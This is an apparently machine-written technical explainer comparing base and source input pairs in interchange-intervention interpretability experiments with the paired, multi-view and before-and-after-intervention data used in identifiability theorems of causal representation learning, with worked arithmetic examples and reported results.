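# Counterfactual input pairs in interchange interventions compared with paired and multi-view data

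## Base and source inputs, paired views and identifiability

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. A network passes an input through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses to compute its own. Researchers can read all these numbers but cannot tell just by looking which of them, alone or in combination, represent something a person would recognise, such as a running total or the grammatical subject of a sentence. The interchange intervention is one of the main experiments for identifying them. The investigator runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a simple hypothesis about the network predicts.

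Researchers in causal representation learning start with data rather than a network. They assume that hidden variables generated the data, as the colour of a cube and the position of a lamp generate a photograph, and they prove theorems about when the data suffice to recover those variables. Several of the theorems need paired observations, such as two photographs of the same cube under different lamps, or a scene before and after someone has moved something. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, notes that interpretability researchers have the network's whole computation graph, while in causal representation learning the variables themselves are unknown. Both fields use pairs, but whether the pairs are the same kind of evidence depends on what each field pairs.

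### Three runs on one sum

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 from prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=". The network learned the task perfectly, but correct answers do not show how it reaches them. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, start with the last two, or add all three at once. Each possibility is a high-level model, a small causal model that the investigator writes down as a hypothesis about what the network implements. The first has one intermediate variable, P = X + Y, and the output O = P + Z.

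Take (4, 2, 8) as the base input, the one whose run the investigator will modify. The model gives P = 6 and an output of 14. Take (3, 8, 7) as the source input, the one whose run supplies the value to copy. Here P = 11 and the output is 18. Copying P from the source into the base should give 11 + 8 = 19. (Pîslar and colleagues print the source as (3, 9, 7) with the same 11, 18 and 19. That is a slip, since 3 + 9 is 12, and an 8 in the middle puts it right.)

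| Run | X | Y | Z | P | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Source run | 3 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Patched run | 4 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 19 |

The patched run is the network's run on the base input with values from the source run replacing its own. Its row in the table violates the rule P = X + Y, because 4 + 2 is not 11. The patch is an intervention because it replaces the equation that normally determines P with a fixed value, and only what depends on P is recomputed.

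Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) formally define interchange interventions in *Causal Abstraction*. Given a model M, a source input s and a set of target variables, the investigator runs M on the base input with the targets fixed to the values they take when M runs on s. The same operation applies to the network, where the targets are activations, and to the high-level model, where the target is P. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, the copying changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. The values come from a real run so that the investigator can say what they should mean, which is not possible with a row of zeros or any other invented value. The copied activations should mean "11" because the source's first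 two numbers add up to 11.

A single agreement proves little. Suppose the network added the last two numbers first, and the investigator copied Y + Z instead. The source has Y + Z = 15 and the base has X = 4, so the patched output would again be 19. The two hypotheses give the same output because the source's X and Z are each one less than the base's. With (3, 8, 1) as the source, copying X + Y would give 19 and copying Y + Z would give 13. If the investigator draws both inputs at random, the two hypotheses agree on 6.7 per cent of pairs, so even a wrong model scores above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls such experiments most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way.

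Pîslar and colleagues looked for P in each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, in a trained 256-dimensional subspace (a set of directions in the space of activations). They could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum at layer 11. In between, P = X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, though only partially. They attributed this advantage to reading order, since the network has access to X but not to Z when it processes Y. The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once scored perfectly in every layer, but this is limited evidence for it. The hypothesis predicts that the patched run will return the source's answer, which happens whenever the copied part carries everything about the input that matters for the output.

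### Two pairs

Many papers call the experiment activation patching, but they name the runs differently. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) copies a value from a "corrupted" run into a "clean" one. *From Approximation to Emergence* copies from the clean run into the corrupted one to see whether the lost behaviour returns. The clean input is therefore the base in the first paper and the source in the second.

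The three runs contain two different pairs. One is the base input and the source input, which resemble what causal representation learning calls paired views, two observations that share the values of some hidden variables and differ in others. The resemblance is loose because the definition of an interchange intervention does not require the two inputs to share anything. The base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 8, 7) have no number in the same position, and their rows in the table differ in every column. An investigator who wants the inputs to share a factor has to choose them accordingly. For example, the source (4, 2, 1) shares X and Y with the base, and therefore P, so copying P leaves the output at 14.

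The base run and the patched run form the other pair. They share the same input and weights, and their rows differ only at P and at the output that follows from it. This pair resembles a record of one system before and after an intervention. The source input only supplies the number 11 and does not itself appear in the pair. An argument that only one thing changed may hold for the base and patched runs but fail for the base and source inputs.

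### Hidden variables and what data can determine

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the terms used in work on paired views and identifiability. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that generates the data. The mixing function g is the unknown function that turns the latent variables z into the observation x, so x = g(z). For a photograph of a cube lit by a lamp, z might hold the cube's colour and the lamp's position, while x holds a million pixel values. Most identifiability theorems assume that g never maps two different values of z to the same x, because otherwise z could not be recovered from x.

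Latent variables may also influence one another. Each then has an equation of the form zᵢ = fᵢ(causes of zᵢ, εᵢ), where the exogenous noise εᵢ covers everything that determines zᵢ other than its causes in the model. Komanduri and colleagues give the example of altitude affecting temperature. At a weather station, the day's wind and cloud would be part of the noise in the equation for temperature.

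A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that produce the same distribution of observations must be the same version. This condition is usually too strict, so theorems prove identifiability up to a stated ambiguity, meaning that every version that produces the same distribution as the true one matches it except for that ambiguity. A common result is identifiability up to reordering and rescaling, where each latent variable is recovered separately but the variables' original order and units remain unknown. The rescaling may be nonlinear, as long as it acts on each variable alone. A weaker result is block-identifiability, where a group of latent variables is recovered as a whole but the coordinates within it remain undetermined. These results assume unlimited data, so they do not guarantee that a given algorithm will recover the latent variables from a finite sample.

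Plain, unpaired observations fail this test even in a very small case. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent latent variables, each with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are again two independent standard normal variables. This also follows from the density, which is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) and so depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves. Now compare a model that has latent variables z and mixing function g with one that has latent variables u and a mixing function that first reverses the rotation and then applies g. Both models predict the same distribution of observations, so no amount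 of further data of this kind can distinguish them.

Independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover independent sources from their mixtures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) credits Comon's 1994 work with showing that independent, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable when the mixing is linear. When the mixing is nonlinear, independence and non-Gaussianity are not enough. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a construction, published by Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999, that transforms each variable separately to have a normal distribution, rotates the results, and then reverses the transformations. The new variables have the same distribution as the originals but are mixtures of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) recounts an older construction, from 1952,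 in which Darmois turned observed variables into independent ones step by step, using the distribution of each given those before it. The resulting variables are independent but may be unrelated to the real sources.

*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) states the modern form of the theorem. When latent variables have independent distributions, infinitely many generative models fit the same data, and in each of them every recovered variable mixes the true ones, so no method can give an answer that is correct for all of these models.

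The impossibility holds only without further assumptions, and researchers have found several that help even when the data is unpaired. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* assumes that the sources influence the observations in a sparse pattern. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that the latent variables can be recovered from unpaired data, up to reordering and rescaling of single variables, if the mixing function satisfies a geometric constraint and at most one latent variable is Gaussian.

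The same ambiguity occurs inside a network. Song writes a layer's activations as a product x = WA, where W lists directions and A gives the amount of each. For any rotation R, the product (WR)(R⁻¹A) gives identical activations with different directions, so no analysis of the activations alone can distinguish the two descriptions.

### What a pair adds

Paired observations can rule out the 45-degree rotation if only one latent variable changes within each pair, which no number of single observations could do. For example, if the true latent variables go from (1, 2) to (3, 2), the rotated coordinates go from (2.12, 0.71) to (3.54, −0.71). Both rotated coordinates change, which violates the assumption that only one does.

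The rule still holds if the two coordinates are swapped or either is measured on another scale, so the theorems often identify the coordinates only "up to reordering and rescaling". The rule also needs enough variety in the pairs, because pairs that change only z₁ do not test how a proposed description handles a change in z₂. Komanduri and colleagues list a similar result for pairs recorded before and after an intervention whose target, the variable it changes directly, is unrecorded.

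The rule is an assumption about the world and can be false. If the true variables always move together, for instance from (1, 2) to (3, 4), the rotated coordinates go from (2.12, 0.71) to (4.95, 0.71). Only one rotated coordinate changes, so the rule selects the wrong axes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe how this problem arises in practice. If every pair of texts that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, a method that learns from the pairs will not recover sentiment and topic separately.

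### Three kinds of causal question

Pairs also differ in the kind of causal question they can be used to answer. An associational question is about regularities in observed data, such as whether activations vary with X + Y from prompt to prompt. An interventional question is about what happens, over a range of cases, when someone sets a variable to a chosen value. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in one case that actually occurred if a variable had been different and the case's exogenous noise had stayed the same.

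Moving many weather stations 500 metres uphill and averaging their readings estimates the average result of an intervention. A counterfactual is what one particular station would have recorded last Tuesday if it had been 500 metres higher, with the same wind and cloud. The wind and cloud are the noise in this example, and the counterfactual depends on keeping them as they were. Komanduri and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to infer the noise from what happened, change the variable, and compute the consequences with the inferred noise in place.

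*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* treats patching as an intervention in the strict sense, written do(P = 11) in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Joshi and colleagues agree, but argue that patching is only an intervention. It carries out the second of Pearl's three steps for evaluating a counterfactual, they say, but the investigator has no structural model that would justify the first and third. They apply the same argument to interchange interventions, which on their account test a regularity across many input pairs.

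This objection seems too strict for claims about the activations. An ordinary network computes its output scores deterministically, so its input and weights fix everything and leave no noise to infer. The patched run keeps the same input and weights, so it gives exactly what this network would have produced on (4, 2, 8) with these particular activations overwritten. The objection has more force when the claim is about P. Saying that the answer would have been 19 "had the partial sum been 11" assumes that the overwritten activations hold the partial sum and nothing else of consequence. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open research question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

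*Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions of interpretability research, lists some of the conditions patching depends on. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate parallel circuits that were dormant in the base run, and the measured behaviour must reflect the property of interest. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a value from one run may be incompatible with the context of the other.

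### What an edited input changes

Investigators often make the source input by editing the base input. Such an input counterfactual is meant to change one property and keep the rest. The edit is itself an intervention, and Joshi and colleagues list prompt changes as a separate class from changes to activations, learned features and weights. But the edit acts on the input, which leaves open which internal variables it changes.

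In the addition model, changing the base from (4, 2, 8) to (4, 7, 8) raises P to 11 and the output to 19. The patched run gave the same output, but with Y still at 2. Changing the base to (3, 3, 8) instead alters two of the three inputs but leaves P at 6 and the output at 14. The number of edits to an input is therefore a poor guide to the number of changes inside the model, even when the model has only one intermediate variable.

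Nobody has the equations for a language model. An investigator who swaps one word in a prompt knows which word changed, but the swap may have changed one internal variable or many. The rule that excluded the rotation was about hidden coordinates, and changing only one word does not guarantee that they satisfy it. With a base run and a patched run, the investigator also knows exactly which activations were overwritten, but still has to test whether those activations carry P, only part of P, or P together with something else.

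## Image pairs that share some unknown factors

The rule that excluded the rotated axes allowed only one latent variable to change within each pair. Pairs from real recordings rarely meet this condition. Between two frames of a video of a robot arm, several joints may have moved and the lighting changed, with no record of which variables changed. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs can still suffice to recover the latent variables one by one. The learner needs to know how many variables changed, but not which ones.

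### How the pairs arise

The model has d independent latent variables, z = (z₁, …, z_d), and a mixing function g. It draws a value for each variable and renders the first image, x₁ = g(z). It then picks a random set S of d − k variables to keep fixed and redraws the other k from their original distributions, which gives z̃ and the second image, x₂ = g(z̃). The learner receives x₁ and x₂ but not z or S.

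In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already studied which kinds of weak supervision, including pairs matched on a factor, guarantee recovery. Their guarantees required annotations of what the images in a group had in common, and Locatello and colleagues removed that requirement.

The theorem has four main conditions. The latent variables must have continuous distributions. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The learner must know k, which must be the same for every pair. For each variable zᵢ, two independent draws of S must have a positive probability of sharing only zᵢ. Given unlimited pairs, any model of this form that reproduces their distribution then recovers the true latent variables, up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each variable.

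The proof uses another model that fits the same pairs. Its coordinates are a smooth, invertible function of the true variables, and in each pair, d − k of these coordinates must stay the same. A coordinate that stays the same cannot depend on a redrawn variable, because it would then differ between the two images in at least some pairs.

Suppose a scene has five latent variables (hue, size, rotation, lamp height and camera angle) and two of them change in each pair. Some pairs share hue, size and rotation, and others share rotation, lamp height and camera angle. If a coordinate of a rival representation stays the same in both kinds of pair, it can depend only on rotation. The learner can sort the pairs without labels by checking which coordinates stay the same.

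The overlap condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Two sets of d − k variables with a single member in common contain 2(d − k) − 1 different variables, which cannot exceed d, so k must be at least (d − 1)/2. With seven latent variables, at least three would have to change in every pair, so the theorem as stated would not cover pairs that differ in only one. The argument still works for such pairs. If each pair redraws one variable, every rival coordinate stays the same except when one particular variable changes, so it can depend only on that variable.

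### Tying coordinates together

For the practical method, Locatello and colleagues adapted the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder maps an image to a probability distribution for each of a few coordinates (ten in their experiments), and the decoder reconstructs the image from values drawn from these distributions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal.

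For each pair of images, the algorithm takes the following steps:

1. It encodes both images and computes, for each coordinate i, the divergence δᵢ between the two resulting distributions.
2. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
3. It treats coordinates with δᵢ below τ as shared and replaces their two distributions with an average.
4. It reconstructs both images, using the averaged coordinates for both and the remaining coordinates separately.

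If four coordinates have divergences of 0.1, 0.3, 5.1 and 0.2, the threshold is 2.6 and only the third counts as changed. The other three are averaged and now hold the same value for both images, so the decoder can use only the third to reproduce the differences between the images. This encourages the model to encode whatever varies within a pair in few coordinates, and the threshold removes the need to know k.

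Locatello and colleagues say that the threshold always gives the correct k once the encoder has separated the variables. This seems too strong, because the threshold can miss a small change when another change is large. With divergences of 0, 0, 5 and 1, two variables have changed, but the threshold is 2.5, so the algorithm ties the fourth coordinate as if its variable had not changed.

They tested the method on five image datasets with known latent variables, training 6,000 models on pairs and comparing them with 9,000 trained on single images. The table gives median scores on DCI disentanglement, a measure that is high when each recovered coordinate helps predict only one true variable. The number of variables that changed varied randomly across these pairs. Ada-GVAE is the version of the method that uses an arithmetic average.

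| Dataset | Best of six methods without pairs | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| SmallNORB | 32.7% | 33.8% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 94.6% |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.7% | 40.1% |

Pairs helped on all five datasets, though hardly at all on SmallNORB. Only the Shapes3D score comes near the full recovery the theorem guarantees. The theorem does not strictly apply to any of these datasets, because their latent variables are discrete and the training used finite data and an approximate objective.

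The method did best when only one variable changed per pair, and its scores fell steadily as more changed. Labelling the changed variable generally improved the results further, provided that it was the only one. When other variables had also changed, labelling just one gave worse results than using no label, because the older methods that rely on the label tie together everything not labelled as changed.

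### When the same part is always shared

Every latent variable changes in at least some of these pairs, but another common kind of pair always keeps some latent variables the same. For example, engineers often train the encoder in an image-recognition system to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph, such as a crop and a recoloured version. They choose the alterations, called data augmentations, so that the object remains recognisable.

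Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, modelled data augmentation with latent variables. They divided z into content c, which is the same in both views, and style s, a random part of which changes. The same mixing function f produces both views, f(c, s) and f(c, s̃). Unlike Locatello and colleagues, they did not assume that the latent variables are independent. Content variables may depend on one another, and content may influence style, as when an animal's species affects its colour. Under this reading, an augmented image is a counterfactual that shows how the same scene would have looked in a different style.

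Their theorem shows that content can be recovered as a block. A function g block-identifies the content c if its output ĉ contains all the information in c and nothing else, meaning that ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. With two content variables, the output (c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂) satisfies the definition, because c₁ and c₂ can be calculated from it. The output c₁ alone does not, because c₂ is missing. The output (c₁, c₂ + s₁) also fails, because its second component depends on the style variable s₁.

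The encoder g in the most practical version of the theorem outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term measures alignment, or how closely the outputs for the two views agree. A useless encoder could align them perfectly by returning the same constant for every image. The second term prevents this by rewarding entropy H, which measures how spread out the outputs are. On the unit cube, entropy is highest when the outputs are uniformly distributed.

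The proof first shows that an encoder can achieve perfect alignment and maximum entropy together. One such encoder extracts the true content and then makes it uniform using the Darmois construction described above. Any encoder that minimises the objective must therefore achieve both.

The output of such an encoder must depend on content alone. If it also depended on a style variable, some pairs would produce different outputs and alignment would not be perfect, because the theorem assumes that every style variable has a positive probability of changing, including to values close to the original. The function from content to output must also be invertible, because it maps the content smoothly onto a cube of the same dimension, with uniform density.

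The encoder discards style, but the argument does not show that it separates the content variables from one another. The two images in every pair share the values of all the content variables, so the pairs cannot be used to tell those variables apart. An encoder that mixes them with the Darmois construction scores as well as one that keeps them separate.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried to predict the true variables from the encoder's output. R², the share of variation that the prediction explains, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for content in every setting. For style, it was 0.07 or less when all the variables were independent, but rose to 0.80 when content influenced style. A style variable that depends strongly on content can be predicted from content, so the higher R² does not mean that the encoder had retained style.

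They also rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. When they made the second view by changing latent variables directly, a simple classifier could always predict the object's class from the representation. Altering the finished image worked less reliably. The classifier scored 1.00 after training with both colour distortion and small crops, 0.42 with colour distortion alone, and 0.14 with small crops alone, which is no better than guessing among seven classes.

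Editing an image differs from changing the latent variable that the edit is named after. Rotating the picture changed the object's position as well as its rotation. Distorting the colours produced combinations that no setting of the scene's hue variables could produce, and the encoder could then use accidental regularities of the distortion as content in place of the object's class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentation implicitly determines what counts as content, and advise caution about using augmentations to isolate a particular property.

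### Three views with different overlaps

If two views always share the same factors, those factors can be recovered only as a single block. More views can divide the block if they overlap in different ways. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* that one clean and one noisy view of the same independent latent variables are enough to recover each variable up to an invertible transformation, if the views are sufficiently distinct. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) allow the latent variables to be dependent and each view to show only some of them. For example, an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood sample from one patient depend on different but overlapping aspects of the patient's health.

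One example has six latent variables. The view x₁ depends on all of them except z₆, x₂ on all except z₄, and x₃ on all except z₅. Each view has its own mixing function.

| Views compared | Latent variables they share |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅ |
| x₁ and x₃ | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ |
| x₂ and x₃ | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₆ |
| All three | z₁, z₂, z₃ |

The theorem recovers each set of shared variables as a block by applying the argument from alignment and entropy to each row, with a separate encoder for each view. Yao and colleagues also prove that the intersection of any two identifiable blocks is identifiable. Here, the intersection of any two pairwise blocks consists of z₁, z₂ and z₃.

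The theorem allows one block to be subtracted from another only when the part that remains is independent of the part removed. For example, the block shared by x₁ and x₂ contains z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₅. The learner has this block only as a whole, so z₅ + z₁ would serve as its fourth coordinate just as well as z₅. The learner can reject z₅ + z₁ because it varies with z₁, but only if z₅ itself is independent of z₁, z₂ and z₃.

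A fourth view that depends on everything except z₃ would leave only z₁ and z₂ common to all the views, and z₃ could then be separated under the same independence condition. No combination of these four views can separate z₁ from z₂, because every view depends on both. Separation depends on which variables the views do not share, so adding more views that contain both z₁ and z₂ would not help separate them.

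In simulations of this kind, the recovered blocks explained almost all the variation in the shared variables and almost none in the remaining, independent variables. In a further experiment with two images and a caption of the same scene, a single training run recovered both what the images shared and what an image shared with its caption, which earlier work had treated as separate problems. On ordinary image pairs, Yao and colleagues' method scored 0.42 for disentanglement on a version of MPI3D, compared with 0.11 for Ada-GVAE, and 0.30 compared with 0.09 on another dataset. Both methods have theoretical guarantees of recovery, so the gap must come from training. Yao and colleagues suspect that Ada-GVAE does worse because it has to reconstruct complicated images, which their method avoids.

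### Pairs that shift a few variables by a fixed amount

A different assumption makes independence unnecessary even for separating single variables. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, consider an agent that pushes balls around in a simple scene. Each push k adds a fixed but unknown shift δₖ to the latent variables, so that z becomes z + δₖ. The learner sees the image before and after every push and trains an encoder f, together with a guess δ′ₖ for each push, to satisfy

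f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ.

If the shifts span all d dimensions and some technical conditions hold, the encoder's output is Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant. At this stage, the output may still mix the latent variables z, but only linearly. This result holds for any continuous latent distribution with full support.

Sparse shifts then constrain A, because subtracting the encoder's output before a push from its output afterwards gives Aδₖ = δ′ₖ. If δₖ moves only zⱼ, then δ′ₖ is a multiple of the j-th column of A. The learner also requires δ′ₖ to have a single non-zero entry, so that column can have only one. Since A is invertible, if this holds for every column, A can only reorder and rescale the variables. The learner does not need to know which variable each push moves, or how far.

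When a push moves several variables at once, groups that do not overlap remain mixed inside. If the agent always moves one ball at a time in both directions, the learner can tell the balls apart but not their horizontal and vertical positions. Overlapping groups remove this ambiguity. Let ball 1 be at (h₁, v₁) and ball 2 at (h₂, v₂). Pushing one ball at a time restricts the estimate of h₁ to the form

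a₁h₁ + a₂v₁ + a₃.

Pushing both balls horizontally, and then both vertically, restricts the same estimate to

b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + b₃.

The two expressions must be equal for every position of the balls. Since v₁ appears in only one and h₂ only in the other, a₂ and b₂ must both be zero, which leaves a₁h₁ + a₃. The overlap therefore isolates h₁ up to scale and an offset. Here the learner needs to know which pushes act on the same group, but not what the group contains.

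Ahuja and colleagues tested this on rendered images of two to four balls, using a correlation score on which 1 means the coordinates were recovered perfectly up to reordering and scaling. Moving one coordinate at a time gave scores between 0.975 and 0.994. With two balls, moving two coordinates at a time gave 0.71, or 0.86 when the experiment included every possible pair of coordinates. The result depends on applying the same shifts throughout the data, or at least within every neighbourhood of similar scenes. Later work applies the idea of sparse shifts to the activations of language models.

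Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, study what pairs can determine when the available changes are not varied enough to isolate every latent variable. They let unknown interventions act on arbitrary sets of latent variables, including interventions whose effects spread from one variable to others, and show that the pairs may then determine only a coarser causal model whose variables are groups of the original ones. They also point out that pairs are more informative than two separate collections of images, one from before the interventions and one from after, because pairs reveal the joint distribution, and so which "after" image belongs to which "before" image.

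### How much really stays the same

All these proofs require some latent variables to keep exactly the same values in both views. In *Causal Triplet*, Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) object that such perfect counterfactual pairs, with every other source of variation held fixed, rarely occur naturally. A robot can open a drawer without disturbing the rest of the kitchen, but the camera may move and objects may block one another from view.

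One benchmark contains about 100,000 simulated image pairs and 2,632 pairs from real kitchen videos. A model has to name the action that took place between the two images. On simulated images of single objects, a standard network scored 96 per cent on familiar combinations of action and object but only 36 per cent on new ones. Encouraging the representations of the two images to differ in few coordinates raised the score on new combinations to 47 per cent, though results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. Existing methods still had difficulty finding the latent structure.

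In *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, Alimisis and Diou (2025) made more progress on the same benchmark by representing the action itself. They train this representation to affect few variables and to stay the same across scenes, and they report large improvements over the baselines on simulated and real images. However, their aim is to recognise actions in unfamiliar scenes, and doing this well does not show that the model has recovered the true latent variables.

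### Base and source inputs as two views

Interpretability researchers can choose inputs that share the exact value of a variable. In the addition task, the base input (4, 2, 8) and the source input (3, 3, 1) differ in every position, but both have P = X + Y = 6, so they are two views that share P. An investigator could collect many such pairs, record the network's activations on each input, and train an encoder on the activations to align the two views in each pair while keeping its outputs spread out.

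The theorem on content and style would not apply exactly, since it assumes continuous variables and P takes only 19 values. Even if the encoder did recover P up to an invertible transformation, this would show only that the activations contain enough information to work out P, not that the network ever adds the first two numbers. The layer could store X and Y separately, and the encoder could do the addition itself.

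By choosing the pairs, the investigator also decides in advance which variable the encoder will recover. The two inputs share nothing when described by X, Y and Z, but they share P when described by P, X and Z, which determine the input equally well. If the pairs were chosen to agree on Y + Z, the encoder would recover Y + Z instead, from the same activations in the same network. The choice of augmentation determines what an encoder recovers from photographs in the same way.

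The network ran on both inputs with no edits to its internal state, so the pair provides no evidence about what the output would be if only the activations thought to carry P were different. An interchange intervention on the same two inputs provides some evidence. Copying P alone should leave the output at 14, as with the earlier source (4, 2, 1), while copying Z as well should give 6 + 1 = 7. But the output would also stay at 14 if the copied activations had no effect, so the investigator also needs sources with other values of P.

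In the image pairs studied by Locatello and colleagues, a random set of latent variables changes between the two images and the others keep their values. The learner sees both images but is not told which variables changed. Locatello and colleagues prove that if the set of changed variables varies enough across pairs, the learner can recover every latent variable up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each. If the same variables stay fixed in every pair, as in von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, those variables are only block-identifiable, which means the learner can recover them as a group, up to an invertible transformation of the whole group, but cannot separate them.

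## Observations before and after an unknown intervention

In most of the models behind these image pairs, changing one latent variable does not affect the others, but in many real systems it does. If a robot arm presses a button and a light comes on, the arm and the light both differ between the two images, although the intervention acted only on the arm. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that such pairs can be enough to recover both the latent variables and the causal links among them, even when the learner has no labels for the interventions and no control over them.

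### How a pair arises

The model produces a pair in four steps:

1. It draws an independent noise value εᵢ for each latent variable and computes the variables in causal order, from causes to effects. This gives the state z and the first observation, x = g(z).
2. It draws a target at random, which is either one latent variable or none.
3. It replaces the target's equation with one that ignores the target's usual causes, and draws new noise for it. Every other variable keeps both its equation and its noise value.
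4. It recomputes the variables in causal order, which gives z̃, and renders the result with the same mixing function, x̃ = g(z̃).

The learner receives many pairs (x, x̃), but not the latent variables, the causal graph or the targets. An intervention that cuts a variable off from all its usual causes, as in step 3, is called a perfect intervention. Because the rest of the noise stays the same, x̃ is a counterfactual in the strict sense, like the reading a weather station would have given last Tuesday at a different altitude.

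For example, let z₁ be how hard the arm presses and z₂ the brightness of the light, with z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 2z₁ + ε₂. If the noise values are 1 and 0.5, then z = (1, 2.5). An intervention that sets z₁ to 3 also raises z₂ to 2 × 3 + 0.5 = 6.5. Setting z₂ to 4 instead leaves z₁ at 1, because brightness has no effect on pressure.

Brehmer and colleagues also describe each of these states by its noise encoding e, the noise values that would have produced the state under the original equations. Here e₁ = z₁ and e₂ = z₂ − 2z₁.

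| State | z₁ | z₂ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After setting z₁ to 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| After setting z₂ to 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each intervention changes only the target's noise encoding. Every other variable is still determined by its own equation and its old noise, so solving that equation for the noise returns the old value, even if the variable's causes have changed. The intervention sets the target directly, bypassing its equation. With z₁ at 1, the original equation gives z₂ = 4 only if the noise is 2, so e₂ changes from 0.5 to 2.

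The rule that only one coordinate changes per pair therefore holds for the noise encodings but not for the causal variables. A learner that relied on this rule alone could recover e₂ = z₂ − 2z₁, a mixture of pressure and brightness, instead of brightness itself.

### What the pairs determine

The theorem compares two models that both generate pairs in this way. It has the following conditions:

- Both models have the same number of latent variables, and every latent variable and every noise variable is a single real number.
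- The noise variables are independent of one another, with continuous densities that are positive everywhere.
- The causal graph has no cycles, and the latent variables have no independencies beyond those the graph implies. This second requirement, called faithfulness, rules out effects that cancel exactly.
- For any fixed values of a variable's causes, its equation turns noise into the variable smoothly and invertibly, with a smooth inverse. The mixing function is smooth and invertible in the same way.
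- All interventions are perfect and have one target or none. Each latent variable is the target with positive probability, and so is the empty set.

Under these conditions, the two models produce the same distribution of pairs if and only if they are the same model up to reordering and a separate smooth, invertible transformation of each variable. A learner with unlimited pairs can therefore recover the variables, the causal graph, the equations and the probability of each intervention, up to these changes. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a row of dominoes. One model records whether the first, second and third stones from the front are standing, and another records whether the first, second and third from the back have fallen. Both models describe the same row and causal chain.

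The proof compares two models that fit the same pairs, with latent variables z and z′ and mixing functions g and g′. Since both mixing functions are invertible, φ = g′⁻¹ ∘ g maps the first model's latent variables for an image to the second's. The proof has to show that φ never mixes variables.

The argument begins by matching the intervention targets in the two models. With n latent variables, a pair of states contains 2n numbers, but for a given target it has only n + 1 degrees of freedom: the n original noise values and the target's new value. The pairs for each target therefore lie on a lower-dimensional surface. In the example, interventions on z₁ preserve z₂ − 2z₁, and interventions on z₂ preserve z₁. The surfaces for different targets overlap only in a set of probability zero, so φ must map each surface in one model onto a single surface in the other. A learner could therefore group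 the pairs by target without knowing what any target is.

The next step uses the fact that the interventions are perfect. When zᵢ is the target, its new value is independent of the entire previous state, and the same must hold for the matching variable z′ⱼ in the second model. The new value of zᵢ and the previous state together determine everything after the intervention, so the new value of z′ⱼ is a function of these two. This function must turn the distribution of new zᵢ values into a distribution of new z′ⱼ values that is the same for every previous state. On the real line, only two smooth functions can do this. One sends each percentile to the same percentile, and the other reverses their order. A smooth function cannot jump from one to the other as the previous state varies, so z′ⱼ depends on zᵢ alone.

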